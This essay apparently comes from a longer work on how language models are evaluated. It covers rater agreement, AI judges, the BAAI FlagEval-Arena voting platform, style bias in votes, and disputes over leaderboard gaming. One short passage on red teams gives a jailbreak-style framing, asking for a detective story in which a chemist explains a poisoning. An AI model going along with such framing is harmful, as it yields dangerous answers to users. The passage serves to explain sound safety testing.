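The obvious check on consistency is to give two people the same answers and count how often their verdicts match. But two people tossing coins would also match half the time. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

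κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two raters each pass half of a model's essays. By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The same 80 per cent agreement can also be worthless. If two raters each pass 90 of 100 essays and never fail the same one, they agree on 80 essays. Chance agreement is 82 per cent, so κ is slightly below zero.

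Kappa doesn't show whether the raters are right, since they may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. A low kappa can also reflect reasonable disagreement, for example about which of two poems is better, rather than careless work.

### AI judges since 2023

Evaluators have since begun to use AI judges routinely, but many still have people do part of the work. HKU Business School in Hong Kong marks some answers with a program, some with a language model and some with human experts. Jiang, Li and Miao used both human and AI judges in their January 2024 comparison of 14 models, but based the overall ranking on the human marks and on accuracy in subject tests.

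The best result for AI judges comes from LLMEval-Med, a 2025 Chinese medical test with 2,996 questions drawn from patient records and expert-written clinical scenarios. LLMEval, the project behind it, reports that human and machine marking agreed 92.36 per cent of the time. Assuming that figure refers to whether an answer was usable, κ would be about 0.85 if both judges accepted half the answers and about 0.58 if they accepted nine in ten.

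Either value would be respectable, and hard to reconcile with Lin's remark about AI aids in 2023. But LLMEval used automatic marking for only four of the test's five parts. People marked the fifth, which covers medical writing, the kind of task Lin had said needed human judges.

BAAI's own team had less success with AI help in 2025, when Zheng and colleagues tried to sort users' requests by topic with inexpensive language models. The models made so many mistakes on long Chinese requests that the team labelled about 2,000 by hand. The best models might have done better. Lin's statement that only people can do subjective evaluation is out of date, but her advice to keep people involved still looks sensible for evaluating writing.

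### Hostile questions

Lin wanted the red team to consist of people who had taken no part in developing the model. She didn't explain why, but presumably it was because developers know which requests they have prepared the model for. A developer who has trained it not to explain how to make a poison will probably test it by asking directly, while an outsider might ask for a detective story in which a chemist explains the murder.

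A model can pass a red team's test and still give many harmful answers. Suppose a red team asks 1,000 questions typical of what users ask and gets no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers were 3 in 1,000, the team would still have about a 5 per cent chance of this result (0.997^1000). At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would produce 3,000 harmful answers daily. Red teams look for weak points to improve their chance of finding failures, but their results then no longer show how often ordinary users would get harmful answers.

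### Votes on FlagEval-Arena

BAAI also collects judgements from the general public. It opened FlagEval-Arena in late September 2024 and advertised it on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to attract people outside the AI field. FlagEval-Arena had tens of thousands of valid votes by the time Zheng and colleagues described it in 2025.

Users who can't think of a request can pick one that BAAI has written. Voters can call either of the two answers "better" or "much better", declare a tie, or reject both, and they learn the models' names only after voting. The platform also compares models that answer questions about images or generate pictures and videos. Because videos take long to generate, users vote on ones made in advance.

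BAAI calculates the ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once. The model predicts the chance of a win from the difference between two ratings, as the chess formula does. "A is much better" counts as a full win for A, "A is better" as three quarters of a win, and a tie as half. If every voter chose "A is better", A would be rated about 191 points above B on the chess scale.

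The extra choices hardly affected the ranking, but they may have affected how people voted. Only 15 per cent of votes were ties or rejections of both answers, compared with 36 per cent in a sample from LM Arena. LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known site of this kind and offers four choices instead of six. Zheng and colleagues think the extra choices are the most likely cause of the difference, but the two sites also have different users and models.

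In March 2025 OpenAI's o1-mini led BAAI's text ranking with 1,149 points, ahead of the Chinese models Doubao-pro (1,135), Nanbeige2-Turbo (1,132) and GLM-4-Plus (1,125). BAAI ranked all four joint first because their margins of error overlapped. o1-mini's 24-point lead over GLM-4-Plus means users would prefer it only about 53 or 54 times in 100.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, among the strongest in English, were missing from BAAI's top ten. They placed clearly higher in LM Arena's general ranking but also fell short of the top in its ranking for Chinese requests, so language explains the difference better than anything peculiar to BAAI's platform. BAAI's users also asked for different things. About 68 per cent of the sampled requests sought information, 13 per cent were for writing and 8 per cent concerned programming. Nearly all the latest models could handle such requests, so the votes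 did little to separate them.

Votes also reflect the experience of using a model, including how long it takes to answer. When BAAI first added models that reason at length before answering, its users strongly preferred faster ones, and it created a separate mode for people willing to wait. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, calls such votes the closest available measure of user satisfaction but warns that they don't reveal what a model is bad at. A publisher who needs legible captions in its pictures could choose the top-ranked image model and find that it misspells them.

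### Votes for style

A tidy answer may win votes whatever it contains. To estimate this effect, Zheng and colleagues added four features of style to the Bradley-Terry calculation. The chance p that A wins then follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of A − ability of B + Σ c·x

where x is A's lead over B on one feature, such as length, and c is the weight that best fits the votes.

| Feature | Weight on LM Arena | Weight on FlagEval-Arena |
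|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.191 | 0.231 |
| Headings | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| Lists | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Bold text | −0.001 | 0.170 |

With these weights, a model that leads an equally able rival by one unit on every feature would win about 56 per cent of votes on LM Arena and 65 per cent on FlagEval-Arena. After BAAI adjusted for style, the text models' scores moved closer together and o1-mini dropped from joint first to joint third. LM Arena makes a similar adjustment, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

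These weights show a correlation, which Zheng and colleagues treat with caution. In a sample they read, the well-formatted answers also tended to be more thorough. If good models both format well and answer well, the adjustment penalizes them for harmless formatting. BAAI could settle the matter by showing some voters an answer with headings and bold type and others the same words as plain text.

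BAAI's debate contest was partly a response to this problem. Two models argue opposite sides of a question and answer each other's points. Debate experts assess their logic, depth and language, while an audience votes separately. In its November 2024 announcement on Hugging Face, BAAI reported that a few hundred matches were enough to show clear differences between some models, but it was still waiting for more expert reviews before releasing detailed findings. Skill in debate is also a narrow basis for choosing a model for a task such as summarising contracts.

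### Entering many versions

Companies can also try to improve their rank directly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million LM Arena comparisons involving 243 models. They found that some companies tested many unnamed versions and then published the score of only one. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten in the first three months of 2025.

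Even identical versions can get different scores by chance. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LM Arena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can enter many versions and publish only the best score takes advantage of this noise.

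The two sides disagree about how many points testing multiple versions adds. Singh and colleagues report two incompatible results from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LM Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

BAAI's figures make LM Arena's estimate look reasonable as a measure of the gain from luck alone. A text model with around 3,000 votes on FlagEval-Arena has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, or a standard error of 6. The best of 50 equally good versions would beat their average by about 2.2 standard errors, or 13 points. To gain 100 points from ten versions, a company would need their scores to be spread about ten times as widely, so most of the gain would come from real differences between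 the versions.

Singh and colleagues also found such a difference when they entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. LM Arena thinks it is good if votes help a company find its best model. But the version these voters like best may not be the most accurate, and a laboratory with a single entry has no versions to choose from.

Companies can also train on the requests that users send. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent when such data made up 70 per cent of its fine-tuning examples. LM Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The result does show that developers can train a model to score higher with an AI judge, though Singh and colleagues saw little benefit on other tasks.

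One dispute over the figures is mostly about definitions. LM Arena complained that the paper put open models' share of the site's activity at 8.8 per cent, when the real share was 40.9 per cent. The paper's 8.9 per cent covers only fully open-source models. It separately lists models that people can download without full details of how they were made, at 29.7 per cent. Together, the two categories make up 38.6 per cent, close to LM Arena's figure.

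Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclose that they had entered Cohere models. LM Arena was defending its own product. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought the site's first replies avoided the main point, that companies could publish only their best version. In its longer response, LM Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes. The rule would not apply to a company that tested exactly ten. Zheng and colleagues, who cite the paper, say they strictly limit the number of entries from any one organisation.

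### Who should do the testing

Developers usually choose which scores to publish, and they gain from high scores, which attract customers, investors and staff. Testing a model involves many decisions about questions, settings and versions, and even honest people tend to make these decisions in ways that favour a result they gain from. This is the case for having someone without that interest do the testing.

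This argument is drawn from the design of FlagEval, which BAAI uses to test other organisations' models. Lin doesn't make it in the lecture.

There is good evidence that developers' choices affect test scores. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron reran a coding test on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had changed the test set-up. Reiter thinks the change could perhaps be justified, but it made comparison with other systems meaningless.

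Developers that evaluate their own models don't always favour them, though. Alibaba's Qwen team built a voting site for image models, and its own model ranked third, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). The team also left out requests for Chinese text in images because most competitors' models couldn't reliably produce it, which probably lost Qwen's model some votes. Outsiders still have to trust that the team ran the site fairly.

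The argument supports outside testing of finished models, but not ending developers' own testing. Lin wanted frequent checks during training, which nobody outside the company could do as quickly.

"Independent" can also mean several things. Lin's red team is independent of the people who built the model, but its members may work for the same employer. A testing company may have no tie to any particular developer but still have a commercial interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluators, gives the example of Scale AI, which publishes its own rankings. Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers, so it may be ranking its customers.

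BAAI is not independent of government. Beijing helps to fund the institute, and a national science and technology grant supported FlagEval-Arena. This needn't affect a test of arithmetic, but it could matter more when evaluators decide which answers about politics or history count as harmful. The March 2025 rankings show no obvious national favouritism, since OpenAI models led both the text ranking and the one for questions about images.

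### BAAI and its own models

BAAI is in a much weaker position when it tests Aquila. Lin made her claim about AquilaChat's performance right after introducing FlagEval and cited the latest evaluation as support. BAAI had built the model, run the platform and chosen which result to announce. Lin also called BAAI's code model the best available in Chinese and English. Both claims may have been true, but they needed an outside test by the argument above.

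Human evaluations can also be hard to check. In October 2023 BAAI announced that a new version of AquilaChat2-34B was close to or better than GPT-3.5 in a subjective evaluation of eight abilities. Readers can't tell from the announcement who the raters were, how closely they agreed, whether they knew which answers came from BAAI's model, or in which abilities the model was better.

BAAI's non-profit status helps a little because it has no shareholders to please, but it still needs funding, researchers and users for its models, and good scores help with all of these. Its open tools help more. With *FlagEvalMM*, for example, anyone can rerun an evaluation of models that work with images and video, though no one can tell from the code whether BAAI chose its tests fairly.

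BAAI's public admission of the GSM8K leak is the best evidence in its favour, because the institute gave up a good score by making it. But the case also shows the limits of self-checking, since the signs of training on MATH were reported by outsiders, Xu and colleagues.

BAAI's later public evaluations involved more outsiders. Stepfun, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu tuned their own entries for the debate contest, while BAAI configured the other eight models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. BAAI said that tuning improved performance significantly, so the results may partly depend on who did the tuning. The public voted in FlagEval-Arena, and no BAAI model appears in the leading places that BAAI published in March 2025. The *FlagEval Findings Report* of September 2025 was closer to an in-house project, with Lin and BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, among its 29 contributors.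 Outsiders took part in the evaluations as contestants, judges and voters, but BAAI controlled the rules and what it published.
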